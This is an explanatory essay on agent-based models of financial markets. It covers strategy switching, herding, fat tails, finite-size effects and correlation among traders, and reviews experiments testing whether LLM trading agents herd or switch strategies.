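In one of Hommes's examples, fundamentalists have to pay for research and trend followers don't. When the price equals fundamental value, the research brings no extra profit, so most traders stop paying for it. If the trend followers extrapolate strongly enough, what happens next depends on β. When β is low, the price stays at fundamental value. When β is higher, the price can settle above or below fundamental value, and when β is higher still, it can move in cycles or chaotically. Traders who respond more sharply to profit (a higher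 β) are more rational in a narrow sense, but they make this market less stable. If AI agents are quicker than people to adopt whichever strategy has just been profitable, they could destabilise a market without imitating anyone.

Switching rules with the same mathematical form can represent different motives. *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia* (2022) describes another version of Franke and Westerhoff's model, which replaces profit in Brock and Hommes's formula with predisposition, herding and misalignment. *Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models* (2018) simulated both versions and found no qualitative difference between them. A rule is a herding rule if the popularity of a strategy enters it directly.

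### Copying a strategy or copying a trade

*Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, by Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues, reviews a model in which Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi combined herding with the pursuit of profit. The model divides chartists into optimists, who buy, and pessimists, who sell. Chartists change mood in response to other chartists and the recent price trend. Traders switch between chartism and fundamentalism by comparing profits. A chartist profits immediately, while a fundamentalist has to wait for the price to return to fundamental value, so traders discount the fundamentalist's expected gain. Popularity also has some influence on switching, because a larger group attracts converts at a higher rate.

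In the water company's case, funds would have switched to chartism because chartists had recently profited, and they would have sold because other chartists were pessimistic.

The two models describe different kinds of imitation. In Lux and Marchesi's model, traders copy whether others buy or sell, which creates one-sided orders and moves the price directly. In Franke and Westerhoff's, they copy a strategy, and a new chartist is about as likely to buy as to sell because chartists' orders are mostly noise. Herding in their model makes the price more erratic without pushing it in either direction. Breeden's warning about agents that respond alike to the same triggers describes behavior closer to one-sided orders. Evidence that AI agents copy one another's trades would therefore support the general worry about herding, but it wouldn't show that they switch strategies, as the third premise requires.

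Traders may also copy a trade because they think others know something they don't. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Suppose each fund does its own research on whether to sell, and this research is right 60% of the time. The first two funds sell. The third fund's research indicates that it shouldn't sell, but the two sales suggest that the other funds' research favored selling. Taken together, the three results give a 60% chance that selling is right, so the third fund sells as well. The fourth fund faces the same choice, because the third would have sold whatever its own research showed. Every later fund then sells too, although there is a 31% chance that the first two were both wrong.

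A cascade is a form of herding that depends on what the funds believe about the share, so one reliable piece of news can end it. Each sale also weakens the cascade by lowering the price, which makes selling less attractive to the next fund. Franke and Westerhoff's traders, by contrast, can follow the majority without believing that it knows anything.

### Acting alike without looking at others

In a common response, funds act alike without influencing one another. Suppose 40 of the fundamentalist funds use the same language model with similar instructions, and the model responds to a 3% fall by starting to follow the trend. When the price falls to £97, all 40 become chartists. Each would have switched even if no other fund had used the model.

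The crash of 19 October 1987 may have been partly a common response. Many large investors used *dynamic hedging*, in which a computer program sells shares as prices fall to limit losses. According to Samanidou and colleagues, a widespread explanation for the crash was that these programs overreacted. One investor's sales could lower the price and trigger another's, without the programs observing one another.

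The explanation isn't certain. Cristelli, Pietronero and Zaccaria (2011), in *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics*, report that the *New York Times* cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit as the reason for that day's 20.5% fall in the S&P 500. Cristelli and colleagues doubt that any particular news caused the crash, and emphasise fear and herding in a crisis.

Counting the chartists on Monday and Friday can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could, by running the same week again but hiding the funds' choices from one another:

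| Explanation | Why a typical fund switched or sold | What happens if funds can't see one another's choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Herding on strategy (Franke and Westerhoff) | Many other funds had become chartists | The pull of the majority disappears |
| Past profit (Brock and Hommes) | Chartists had earned more | Funds still switch |
| Mixture (Lux and Marchesi) | Chartists had earned more, and other chartists were pessimistic | Funds still switch, but pessimism no longer spreads |
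| Information cascade | Earlier sellers seemed to know something | Each fund relies on its own research |
| Common response | Its model reacted to the fall as other funds' models did | Funds still switch |

Hiding the funds' choices also requires hiding clues in the price, because a fund that sees a sharp fall can guess that others are selling. Two other changes would distinguish the remaining cases. Reliable news that the share is still worth £100 should stop a cascade, but it wouldn't necessarily stop funds from joining a popular strategy. Giving the funds different models should stop them from all responding in the same way, but funds that chase profit would still switch strategies if their new models responded to the same earnings.

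## How switching produces fat tails, and how well the model fits real returns

Chartists' orders are noisier than fundamentalists', so each change in the mix of traders changes the size of a typical day's price move. Franke and Westerhoff call this *structural stochastic volatility*.

### How the mix sets the size of daily moves

The random part of a day's return is the impact factor, μ, times the weighted average of the two groups' noise. The noise of one group is independent of the other's, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. If F is the fundamentalists' share of the market and C is the chartists' share, then:

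Daily volatility = μ × √[(F × 0.782)² + (C × 1.851)²]

With 90% chartists, the sum in the brackets is 0.006 + 2.775, or about 2.78. Its square root is 1.67, and multiplying by 0.010 gives a daily volatility of 1.67%. With 90% fundamentalists, the sum is 0.53 and volatility is 0.73%. The noise is therefore about 2.3 times as large when chartists dominate.

| Chartists' share | Daily volatility |
| --- | --- |
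| 0% | 0.78% |
| 15% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 1.00% |
| 90% | 1.67% |
| 100% | 1.85% |

The market is calmest with 15% chartists because the two groups' noise is independent and partly cancels. For the same reason, volatility would change with the mix of traders even if both groups were equally noisy. If both had a noise of 0.782, volatility would range from 0.55% in an evenly split market to 0.78% in a market with only one group.

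Franke and Westerhoff print the variance formula with an extra factor of one half, which doesn't follow from their price equation and is probably a misprint. *Structural Stochastic Volatility in Asset Pricing Dynamics* (2011), their companion paper on the same data, omits the factor, and its noise estimates for the same switching rule are nearly identical, at 0.790 and 1.900. If the first paper's calculations had included the half, its estimates should have been about 40% larger. Including the half would shrink every volatility in the table by the same proportion, so the ratio of 2.3 would not change.

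### Why a changing mix gives fat tails

A common measure of fat tails is *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of returns' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Raising deviations to the fourth power gives extreme days a great deal of weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. (Some authors subtract 3, so that a normal distribution scores zero.)

Suppose the water company's shares are calm on 80% of days, with 90% fundamentalists, and noisy on the other 20%, with 90% chartists. Returns are normally distributed on both kinds of day. If the variance is 1 on calm days, it is 2.29², or 5.25, on noisy ones:

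1. The average variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5.25 = 1.85.
2. The average fourth power is 3 × (0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 5.25²) = 18.9.
3. The kurtosis is 18.9/1.85², or about 5.5.

In this market, the price moves by more than 5% about once in seven years. If returns were normally distributed with the same overall volatility, that would happen about once in 9,000 years.

If the market were noisy every day, however, the kurtosis would again be 3. Large moves would be more common only because all moves would be larger. The same applies to AI agents that act alike. Suppose a very large number of agents trade the water company's shares, their orders are normally distributed, and the correlation between any two agents' orders is 0.02. If this correlation rose permanently to 0.105, the price would be 2.3 times as volatile, but returns would still be normally distributed. If the correlation were 0.02 on 80%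 of days and 0.105 on the rest, the kurtosis would be 5.5.

Constant synchrony only raises volatility. For fat tails, the mix of strategies or the degree of synchrony has to change over time, and for volatility clustering, the volatile days also have to come in spells. Evidence that AI agents trade alike is therefore not enough to predict either, because it also matters whether they trade more alike at some times than at others. One exception is that agents who always respond alike to the same news could pass on fat tails already in the news.

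### Tails that look like a power law

Many researchers describe the tails of returns with a *power law*, under which doubling the size of a move always divides its probability by the same number. According to Samanidou and colleagues, most researchers put the exponent at around 3, which makes that number about 2³, or 8. A move of more than 6% would then be about one-eighth as likely as a move of more than 3%.

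The market that is noisy on 20% of days resembles this at first and then departs from it completely:

| Move | Power law with exponent 3 | Calm and noisy days mixed | Normal, same volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From over 1.5% to over 3% | 8 times rarer | 7 times rarer | 53 times rarer |
| From over 3% to over 6% | 8 times rarer | 225 times rarer | 1.8 million times rarer |

Between 1.5% and 3%, calm days drop out of the tail and noisy days make up more of it, so the probability falls slowly. Beyond 3%, only noisy days are left, and the tail is that of a single normal distribution. Franke and Westerhoff's model allows many mixes between calm and noisy, but its volatility can't exceed 1.85%, so its tail must eventually thin out like a normal distribution's too.

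Standard methods can mistake the mixture for a power law. The *Hill estimator* uses only the largest moves, often the top 5%. It averages the logarithm of each move's ratio to the cutoff, and the estimated exponent is one divided by that average. Applied to the top 5%, it gives an exponent of 6.0 for a normal distribution and about 3.4 for the mixture. The mixture's figure is close to the one for real markets, although the mixture has no power law. Wagner's *Volatility Cluster and Herding* found it difficult to tell whether returns of the German DAX share index had a power-law tail.

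The difference matters most for crashes. The S&P 500 fell 20.5% on 19 October 1987, which would be a move of more than 12 standard deviations in the model even if every trader were a chartist. That day alone would raise the kurtosis of 27 years of returns with 1% volatility to around 40, but the noise in the fitted model can't produce a kurtosis above about 6.6. The model can therefore explain turbulent months but not the 1987 crash, which was the worst day in the data Franke and Westerhoff fitted it to.

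### One cycle of the simulated market

Franke and Westerhoff follow part of a simulated run day by day. If the asset is the water company's share, worth £100, the price on day 1,750 is about £104 and 18% of traders are chartists. Volatility is 0.72%, almost as low as it can be. The price is too close to fundamental value to keep traders fundamentalist, so they slowly switch to chartism.

By day 1,927, eight and a half months later, almost 80% of traders are chartists and volatility has doubled to 1.5%. Random orders have carried the price to about £115, too far from fundamental value for a chartist majority to last. Over the next few hundred days, traders switch back to fundamentalism and volatility falls. On day 2,150, a third are still chartists, the price is about £109 and volatility is 0.8%. Around day 2,550, the market is close to where it started.

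That cycle took about 800 trading days, or a little over three years. In the next, the price drifted below fundamental value, to about £81 at one point, when 96% of traders were fundamentalists. Chartists didn't take over until around day 3,471, when their share settled between 85% and 92%. Volatile spells in the model therefore come at irregular intervals, as they do in real markets.

But the simulated calm periods are too similar. Simulated returns stay within a band of the same width whenever fundamentalists dominate. The S&P 500's band was narrower in the early and mid-1990s than in the 1980s, and then widened again. Franke and Westerhoff admit that a simple model can't easily reproduce such shifts.

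### Fitting the model to the S&P 500

A resemblance between two charts is weak evidence, so Franke and Westerhoff also tested the model statistically against their 27 years of S&P 500 data (6,866 daily returns). They used the *method of simulated moments*, which chooses the parameters that bring a simulation's summary statistics, or moments, as close as possible to those of the real data.

They chose nine moments. The first is the average size of a daily move, and the second is the correlation between one day's return and the next, which should be close to zero. The third is the Hill estimate for the largest 5% of moves. The other six measure volatility clustering through the correlation between the sizes of moves 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 days apart.

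Franke and Westerhoff simulated 68,660 days for each set of parameters and calculated the *loss*, a weighted sum of squared differences between the simulated and real moments. Moments that vary a lot from sample to sample get less weight. They then adjusted seven parameters to minimize the loss. Because the result depends partly on the random numbers in the simulation, they repeated the search 1,000 times and kept the estimate with the median loss, 7.28.

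To judge whether a loss of 7.28 was good, they used the fitted model to generate 1,000 artificial histories, each as long as the real one, and fitted the model to each. If the model were true, a loss above 13.23 would occur only 5% of the time, so they used that as the threshold for rejecting it. The real data's loss was well below the threshold, so the model was not rejected. The *p-value*, the share of artificial histories that the model fitted worse than the real one, was 17.3%. It ranged from 8.7% to 32.6% when the original search used different random numbers.

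This is a good result for a model with seven fitted parameters. A p-value of 17.3% means that if the model were true, a fit at least this poor would occur about one time in six. It doesn't mean that the model has a 17.3% chance of being true.

How demanding the test is also depends on which moments it includes, and Franke and Westerhoff chose features that they had designed the model to explain. They acknowledge that adding enough qualitatively different moments would eventually lead to the model's rejection. For example, they left out the tendency of share prices to have larger falls than rises, because the model treats the two alike. This is a serious omission for anyone using the model to study crashes.

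Bertschinger, Mozzhorin and Sinha (2018), in *Reality-check for Econophysics*, avoided choosing moments by fitting a version of the model to every daily return of the S&P 500 in two periods, 2000 to 2010 and 2009 to 2014. They compared it with GARCH, a standard statistical formula that calculates each day's variance from the previous day's variance and return, without modelling traders. They scored both models by the log-likelihood of each return given all the others, where higher is better. The trader model scored 8,641 against GARCH's 8,574 in the first period and 4,916 against 4,868 in the second. Its lead was modest, since each score had a margin of error of 37 to 53 points, but matching a standard formula is an achievement for a model based on traders' behaviour.

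For the later period, however, the estimation produced two explanations that fit about equally well. In one, chartists are noisier and their share rises sharply when the market is volatile, as Franke and Westerhoff intended. In the other, fundamentalists are noisier, and chartists are usually the majority but become scarce when the market is volatile. The estimated volatility is almost the same in both.

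Both explanations can fit because nobody observes fundamental value. Bertschinger and colleagues let it drift at random and estimated its path from prices, and the estimated path differed between the two explanations. Franke and Westerhoff held fundamental value constant, which may be why they didn't run into this ambiguity. But they assumed this for simplicity, so the returns alone do not establish that chartists are the noisy group.

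### Switching models without herding

In a companion paper, Franke and Westerhoff tested seven versions of the model against each other. All seven share the same demand functions and price rule, but they differ in what makes a strategy attractive. In some, attractiveness depends on the profits that each strategy would have earned in the past. The versions also differ in how quickly the mix of traders responds to attractiveness. In some it responds at once, and in others it responds gradually, as under the switching rule described earlier.

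| What makes a strategy attractive | Herding? | p-value, immediate response | p-value, gradual response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past profit | No | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| Past profit and predisposition | No | 23.5% | 21.3% |
| Past profit, predisposition and herding | Yes | 24.1% | Not reported |
| Herding, predisposition and misalignment | Yes | 32.6% | 24.0% |

All seven versions pass a different test, which compares simulations with resampled real returns. The p-values come from this test, so they aren't comparable with the 17.3% above.

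Franke and Westerhoff's contest is good evidence that a changing mix of noisy strategies can reproduce the measured features of real returns, but weak evidence that herding is what changes the mix. They conclude that herding has a strong role because the version with herding, predisposition and misalignment came first. That version also came first on a second measure, the share of simulations in which all nine moments fell within the real data's confidence intervals. Its share was 26.6% after further tuning, and even resampled real returns reached only 32.6%. But a version based on profit and predisposition, without herding, reached 23.8%, and adding herding raised that only to 24.1%.

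### Other routes to fat tails

In Lux and Marchesi's model, traders switch strategies because of both herding and profit-seeking, and fat tails come from occasional bursts of volatility. When the price is near fundamental value and has no trend, neither chartists nor fundamentalists have an advantage, so the share of each drifts at random. If the share of chartists grows too large, the market becomes unstable and the price swings violently. Large gaps between price and value then make fundamentalism profitable again, so traders switch back to it and the burst ends.

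Lux and Marchesi (1998), in *Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market*, reported a tail exponent of about 2.6, which makes extreme moves somewhat more common than an exponent of 3 does. The parameter for long memory in volatility was about 0.85, where 0.5 would mean no long memory and values nearer 1 mean more persistent volatility. The news about fundamental value in their model has neither fat tails nor clusters, so both must come from the trading. This supports Franke and Westerhoff's general claim, but in Lux and Marchesi's model the bursts come from instability and one-sided orders, and chartists' orders don't need to be noisier than fundamentalists' orders.

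Wagner asked whether herding alone would be enough. His model keeps Lux and Marchesi's three groups but drops the pursuit of profit and any influence of the price on switching. Traders change groups on their own or through recruitment, as Kirman's ants do, and the price depends directly on how many traders are in each group. With only four parameters, this model described the DAX at least as well as Lux and Marchesi's.

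In one test, he counted the days between large moves. If large moves were independent, these waiting times would follow a simple formula. In the real index, very short and very long waits were more common than the formula predicts, as you would expect if large moves cluster. A version of the model with a fixed number of fundamentalists failed this test, so the model had to let traders move between all three groups.

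Wagner concluded that herding was also the dominant mechanism in Lux and Marchesi's model, but his evidence doesn't fully support this. Most of his tests used only 784 trading days, from 1996 to 1999, which he chose because average volatility was steady then. He also points out that nobody had adjusted Lux and Marchesi's parameters to the DAX. His result shows that herding can be enough, but Franke and Westerhoff's contest shows that a model may not need it.

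*Switching by agents between two trading behaviors* (Ghoulmié, 2014) produces volatility clustering without herding or chartists. Informed traders all respond to the same news with the same order, and the other traders take the opposite side. Each trader has a fixed probability of switching roles each day. The size of a price move depends on how far one group outnumbers the other, and because this imbalance changes slowly, large moves cluster. If 1% of traders switch each day, the correlation between the sizes of moves on two different days halves for about every 34 days between them.

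This switching doesn't produce fat tails by itself. Ghoulmié gets them from a separate, rather artificial rule, under which a day with no significant news makes every trader seek information the next day. They then all trade in the same direction, and the kurtosis rises to about 14. The model is still relevant to AI agents because its informed traders act alike through a common response, and their number varies without any imitation.

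Groups of unequal size can also produce fat tails. Cont and Bouchaud's *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets* divides traders at random into groups whose members imitate one another but decide independently of other groups. When a very large group trades, the price moves a long way. According to Samanidou and colleagues, later simulations of this kind gave tail exponents of 2.9 and 3.3, depending on how the researchers arranged the traders. But volatility clustered only if traders became more active when prices rose and less active when they fell. Samanidou and colleagues add that the realistic results depend on very specific settings.

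A model sometimes matches real returns because of a technical choice. Franke (2010), in *On the specification of noise in two agent-based asset pricing models*, examined two other models whose volatility had a realistic long memory, and traced that memory to how their designers had added random noise to the price equation.

### How the modellers reply

Franke and Westerhoff write that every stylised model, including theirs, is "false" by definition, and that testing whether the data reject it is a convenient way to measure how well it performs. *A new structural stochastic volatility model of asset pricing* (2016), which extends their model, similarly argues that such a model is meant to explain some of a real market's most important regularities, not to copy the market exactly.

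This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the model leaves things out. A model that included every trader's budget and every exchange's rules might fit better, but it would be much harder to learn from. But the answer doesn't address the rival models, several of which explain the same regularities with different mechanisms.

Samanidou and colleagues appeal instead to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain. By that standard, they argue, the successful models deserve serious attention even though their traders follow simple rules rather than calculating the best plan. But economists knew about fat tails and volatility clustering long before they built these models, so reproducing those patterns is not much of a prediction. Samanidou and colleagues themselves say they concentrate on "the easier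 task of explaining the past".

A harder test would use evidence that was not used to build or fit the model. For example, the two explanations that Bertschinger and colleagues found make opposite predictions about who is trading when the market is volatile. A monthly survey asking the same traders which strategy they were using could show whether chartists become more or less common in volatile months.

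## Whether the swings survive when there are many traders

The fourth premise is that the noise within each kind of trader doesn't average out in a large population. But in several well-known herding models, the fat tails and volatility clusters fade as the number of traders grows. This happens even though traders who follow one another don't act independently, which seems a good reason to expect the noise to persist.

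Egenter, Lux and Stauffer (1999), in *Finite-size effects in Monte Carlo simulations of two stock market models*, ran Lux and Marchesi's model and Kim and Markowitz's model with varying numbers of investors. Kim and Markowitz had built theirs to study the hedging programs many people blamed for the 1987 crash. As the number of investors went to infinity, some quantities oscillated almost periodically, unlike in a real market. Alfi, Cristelli and colleagues (2008), in *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I*, report that Lux and Marchesi's model gives realistic returns with about 500 traders but not with a very large number. *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* found that realistic returns also disappear outside herding models, in minority games with many traders, where traders gain by choosing the less popular side.

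Real markets don't behave this way. Irle, Kauschke and colleagues (2010), in *Switching Rates and the Asymptotic Behavior of Herding Models*, point out that the number of traders has grown considerably since the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1971, yet returns have not become normally distributed. So either these models have the wrong mechanism, or something makes a large market behave like a small one. *Market Fluctuations* concludes that, if the models are right, the hundred or so most important players dominate real markets and the millions of small investors hardly matter.

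### Recruitment by a few contacts or by everyone

The problem can be traced to Kirman's ant model, in which large colonies hardly herd at all although each ant follows the same rule as in a small colony. With the probabilities used earlier (a 0.2% chance of switching alone and an 85% chance of recruitment at a meeting), the share of ants at one food source is typically 41 percentage points away from 50% in a colony of 100, 7 points away in a colony of 10,000, and 0.7 points away in a colony of a million.

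The swings shrink as the population grows because each switch matters less. If a market grows tenfold and each trader switches as often as before, there are ten times as many switches, but each one changes the mix by a tenth as much. The variance of the random drift is then 10 × (1/10)², or a tenth of what it was. Traders who switch on their own still pull the mix back towards an even split as strongly as before, so it no longer drifts far from that split.

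To keep the drift going, each trader would have to switch ten times as often. That happens if ten times as many others can recruit each trader. Alfarano and Milaković (2007), in *Should Network Structure Matter in Agent-Based Finance?*, the working paper behind their 2009 article *Network structure and N-dependence in agent-based herding models*, derived a formula for this:

Variance of one group's share = 1 / [4 × (1 + 2(a/λ)(N/D))]

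N is the number of traders and D is the average number of contacts per trader. A trader switches groups alone at rate a, and each contact in the other group adds λ to that rate. Market size affects the swings only through the ratio N/D, so they survive in a market of any size if D grows in proportion to N, but die out as the market grows if D stays fixed.

Alfarano and Milaković tested whether the swings survive in large markets by simulating traders on four kinds of network. In three of them, each trader had about ten contacts regardless of the market's size. For these networks, the formula puts the typical distance from an even split at 20 percentage points with 50 traders and only 2 with 5,000. In the fourth, every pair of traders had a 10% chance of being linked, so each trader had about 5 contacts in a market of 50 and 500 in a market of 5,000. The typical distance was 15 points at both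 sizes. The simulations broadly agreed with the formula, though on two of the networks the swings died out somewhat faster than predicted.

The shape of the network made little difference. One of the three networks where the swings disappeared had hubs, a few traders with a great many contacts. *Continuous transition from the extensive to the non-extensive statistics* (2014) also concluded that the behavior of Kirman's model depends on how the average number of contacts grows with the population, not on the network's detailed structure.

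Alfarano and Milaković doubt that people are connected in the way the fourth network requires. If the chance of being linked were constant, someone who deals closely with 30 people in a small town would deal closely with 9,000 after moving to a city 300 times the size. This objection is weaker for AI agents, because a program could read the positions of 9,000 others in a moment if somebody published them.

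Irle and colleagues add that speed matters as well as the number of contacts. When any trader can recruit any other, the number of switches in a given period grows with the square of the population. With 100 traders, it is of the order of 10,000 rather than 100. AI agents could presumably switch that often. But if the rate at which they changed strategy on their own rose in the same proportion, a/λ would stay the same, and the market's swings would be faster but no larger.

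Traders who ignore everyone else can also suppress the swings. In a simulated network of 1,000 traders, Alfarano and Milaković found that the variance halved when 1% of them acted independently, and fell to a seventh when 5% did. The independent traders had this effect because others still watched them. If the independent traders were outside the network, a group of herding traders could dominate a much larger group of independent ones.

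### Large markets that behave like small ones

A market can have many traders but few decision-makers. Alfarano, Milaković and Raddant (2011), in *A Note on Institutional Hierarchy and Volatility in Financial Markets*, simulated 500 leaders who influence one another, each with an average of 1,000 followers who always copy their leader. They had fund managers and their clients in mind. If every leader has the same number of followers, the market swings exactly as it would with the 500 leaders alone.

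Unequal followings make the swings larger. The variance of a group's share started at 0.083 and rose as some leaders gained followers at the expense of others. It approached 0.25, the maximum possible, when one leader had nearly all the followers, because almost the whole market then switched whenever that leader did. Volatility also rose considerably when the best-connected leaders had the most followers.

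A language model that thousands of firms use for trading could be a leader of this kind, even if the firms don't know about one another, provided its copies make similar decisions.

Alfi and colleagues suggest a different way out, in which the number of active traders adjusts. Their model has fundamentalists, chartists who bet that the price will move further from its recent average, and switching by recruitment. They first simulated the switching with three fixed population sizes. With 50 traders, the majority changed too quickly to be realistic. With 5,000, nearly all the traders stayed with one strategy for the whole run. Only with 500 did the market have long spells of each kind with occasional changes between them. (The large market got stuck, instead of settling at an even split as Kirman's ants do, because Alfi and colleagues made traders less likely to switch on their own as the population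 grew.)

A slight preference for fundamentalism also has a larger effect in a large market. In one example, Alfi and colleagues used a preference equivalent to a 0.6% difference in switching rates. By their formula, a market of 50 traders with this preference is about 74% as likely to be nearly all chartists as nearly all fundamentalists. With 500 traders it is 5% as likely, and with 5,000 the market is practically never nearly all chartists.

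They then let traders enter and leave the market. Each trader was active only if the price offered a large enough opportunity. Too many traders made the market calm, so some dropped out, while too few made it volatile, which attracted more. Whether the simulation began with 50, 100, 500, 3,000 or 5,000 traders, it ended up with about 500 active ones, the number at which returns look realistic.

This would explain why markets of very different sizes have similar returns. Cristelli and colleagues also complain that modellers often neglect how much the number of traders varies. But the figure of 500 depends on the model's other parameters, and the mechanism works only if traders lose interest when prices are calm. An AI agent that costs very little to run might keep trading for tiny gains. More agents would then stay active in a calm market, and it might remain calm.

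Alfi and colleagues also simulated a market with a single trader who switched between the two strategies at random. This market still produced fat tails and some volatility clustering, even though the trader had nobody to imitate. A market of 10,000 identical AI agents that always switched together would behave the same way.

### What Franke and Westerhoff assume

In Franke and Westerhoff's model, the mix of traders keeps changing in a market of any size. Traders respond to the price and to the majority in the whole market, not to chance meetings with other traders, so a large price move affects all of them at once. Franke and Westerhoff write that with enough traders, the randomness in individual switching decisions can be neglected.

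Franke and Westerhoff don't apply this reasoning to the traders' orders. The noise in each demand function belongs to an "average" fundamentalist or chartist, and it is equally large whether the group has ten members or ten million. They say that the noise stands for differences within the group. Fundamentalists may estimate fundamental value differently or react more or less strongly to a mispricing. But if these differences are independent from one trader to the next, they mostly cancel in a large group. The noise remains large only if the traders' errors are correlated, which Franke and Westerhoff never state as an assumption.

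A great deal depends on it. Suppose the water company's shares have 5,000 fundamentalists and 5,000 chartists, each with noise of the estimated size but independent of everyone else's. The noise in each group's average order shrinks by a factor of √5,000, or about 71. Daily volatility falls from 1% to 0.014%, and a £110 share moves by less than 2p on a typical day. (This supposes that the market gets deeper as traders join, which is what a fixed impact factor for demand per trader implies.)

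The cycle between strategies would stop too. Random orders would no longer move the price far enough from £100 to end a chartist majority, so the market would stay at about 93% chartists, with the price nearly always within 3% of fundamental value. Herding would be as strong as before but would have almost no effect on the price.

Models that follow Brock and Hommes take a similar shortcut. According to Alfarano and Milaković, these models need market-wide noise, and modellers have to tune its size carefully to get realistic returns.

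### How many independent traders a crowd amounts to

How much of the noise survives depends on the correlation between traders' orders. Suppose there are n traders, each trader's order has variance σ², and any two orders have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum has n terms of σ², one for each trader, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², two for each pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average order:

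[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. Some of the noise therefore remains however many traders there are, unless r is exactly zero.

The average order of n independent traders has a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the formula above gives the *effective number of independent traders*, the number of independent traders whose average order would be equally noisy:

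Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Correlation between any two traders | 100 traders | 10,000 traders | 1,000,000 traders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 | 999 |
| 0.04 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.41 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The effective number of independent traders cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between traders. At a correlation of 0.04, which would be hard to notice by watching two traders, 10,000 traders are as noisy as 25 independent ones. Adding another 990,000 traders would reduce volatility by about 0.1%. If the correlation rose to 0.41 in a crisis, volatility would be 3.2 times as high with the same number of traders.

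For AI agents, then, measuring the correlation between their orders matters more than counting the agents. Researchers have begun to measure such correlations among LLM agents.

The formula also allows another explanation for the second premise, that chartists are noisier. In Franke and Westerhoff's estimates, the variance of the chartists' noise is 5.6 times that of the fundamentalists'. Individual chartists may be more erratic, but in a large market the same ratio would arise if each were only as erratic as a fundamentalist and chartists' errors were 5.6 times as correlated, for instance with a correlation of 0.22 instead of 0.04. AI agents could therefore make a market volatile by switching to a strategy under which their errors are more correlated, even if each agent traded as steadily as before.

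We can't always tell from an average correlation which agents are acting alike. Suppose every pair among 10,000 agents in one market has a correlation of 0.04. In a second market of the same size, 2,000 agents run one model and always place the same order, while the other 8,000 are independent. The effective number is 25 in both markets. A regulator could remove nearly all the common noise in the second market by getting those 2,000 agents to use different models, but the first market has no such group.

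Researchers also can't tell from the correlation whether the agents are wrong, since they may agree because they are right. When the water company's dividend cut lowers the value of its shares from £100 to £95, nearly all the agents sell at £100, whether their estimates are scattered around £95 or they all misread the announcement and settle on £85. Their first orders are almost perfectly correlated in both cases, but their errors are correlated only in the second. To measure those errors, researchers have to know what the shares are really worth. They know this in a simulated market, where they set the value, but seldom in a real one.

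## Whether AI agents imitate one another and switch strategies

The third premise is that traders switch between strategies and are drawn to the majority. Experiments on LLM agents have so far given it little support. In simulated markets, these agents rarely follow the crowd unless researchers instruct them to in the *prompt*, the text that sets a language model's task. Many do follow price trends, and some keep to one strategy even when it loses money.

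### A direct test of the switching rule

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing Franke and Westerhoff's rule on AI agents. They gave 32 agents cash and shares in five US companies and had them trade through the 253 trading days of 2024. Each agent traded either as a chartist, relying on prices, volumes and moving averages, or as a fundamentalist, relying on company accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent saw its own profit, the average profit of the opposite style and the number of agents using each style, and then decided whether to switch.

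Li and colleagues also wrote up to four traits into each agent's prompt: loss aversion (here, a reluctance to change style after a loss), herding, sensitivity to the other style's profits, and sensitivity to mispricing. Herding and mispricing are terms in Franke and Westerhoff's switching index, while relative profit drives switching in Brock and Hommes's model. Each combination of traits and starting style appeared once, so each trait was given to 16 of the 32 agents.

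Li and colleagues ran the year with four language models. For each trait, they calculated a score and tested whether the 16 agents with the trait scored higher than the other 16. The table gives the p-values; a low value is evidence that the trait had an effect. The last column is for simple fixed-rule programs based on Lux and Marchesi's model.

| Trait | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 | Fixed rules |
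| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss aversion | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Herding | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Relative profit | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.0003 |
| Mispricing | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.016 |

Loss aversion had a significant effect in all four models, herding only in Qwen, and mispricing in none. The fixed-rule programs passed all four tests, so the tests can detect these traits. The tests also don't seem to produce false positives. Li and colleagues found no significant differences in any model when they removed the traits from the prompts and grouped the agents at random.

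Qwen's result is still weak evidence of herding. If the herding prompt had no effect on any model, at least one of the four tests would give a p-value of 0.04 or less about 15% of the time. The herding score is also limited to the switches an agent makes, and averages the share of agents already using each style it switches to. An agent that switches three times, into styles with shares of 50%, 60% and 70%, scores 0.60, while an agent that switches only once, into a style with a 70% share, scores 0.70. So Qwen agents with the herding trait chose more popular styles when they switched, but the score doesn't show that popularity made them switch more often.

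The results for the other three models don't rule out herding. The test compares agents that have a herding prompt with agents that don't, so if all the agents already leaned towards the majority, the prompt might add nothing. The test is also insensitive, because with 16 agents in each group, a difference is significant only if an agent with the prompt outscores one without it at least about 67% of the time. The figure was 68% for Qwen and 54% or 55% for the others.

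A cleaner experiment would show an agent the same prices and profits several times and change only the reported popularity of each style. Franke and Westerhoff's estimates provide a benchmark. Other things being equal, their chartists are nearly five times as likely to become fundamentalists when fundamentalists make up 80% of the market as when they make up 20%, a difference that would be easy to detect.

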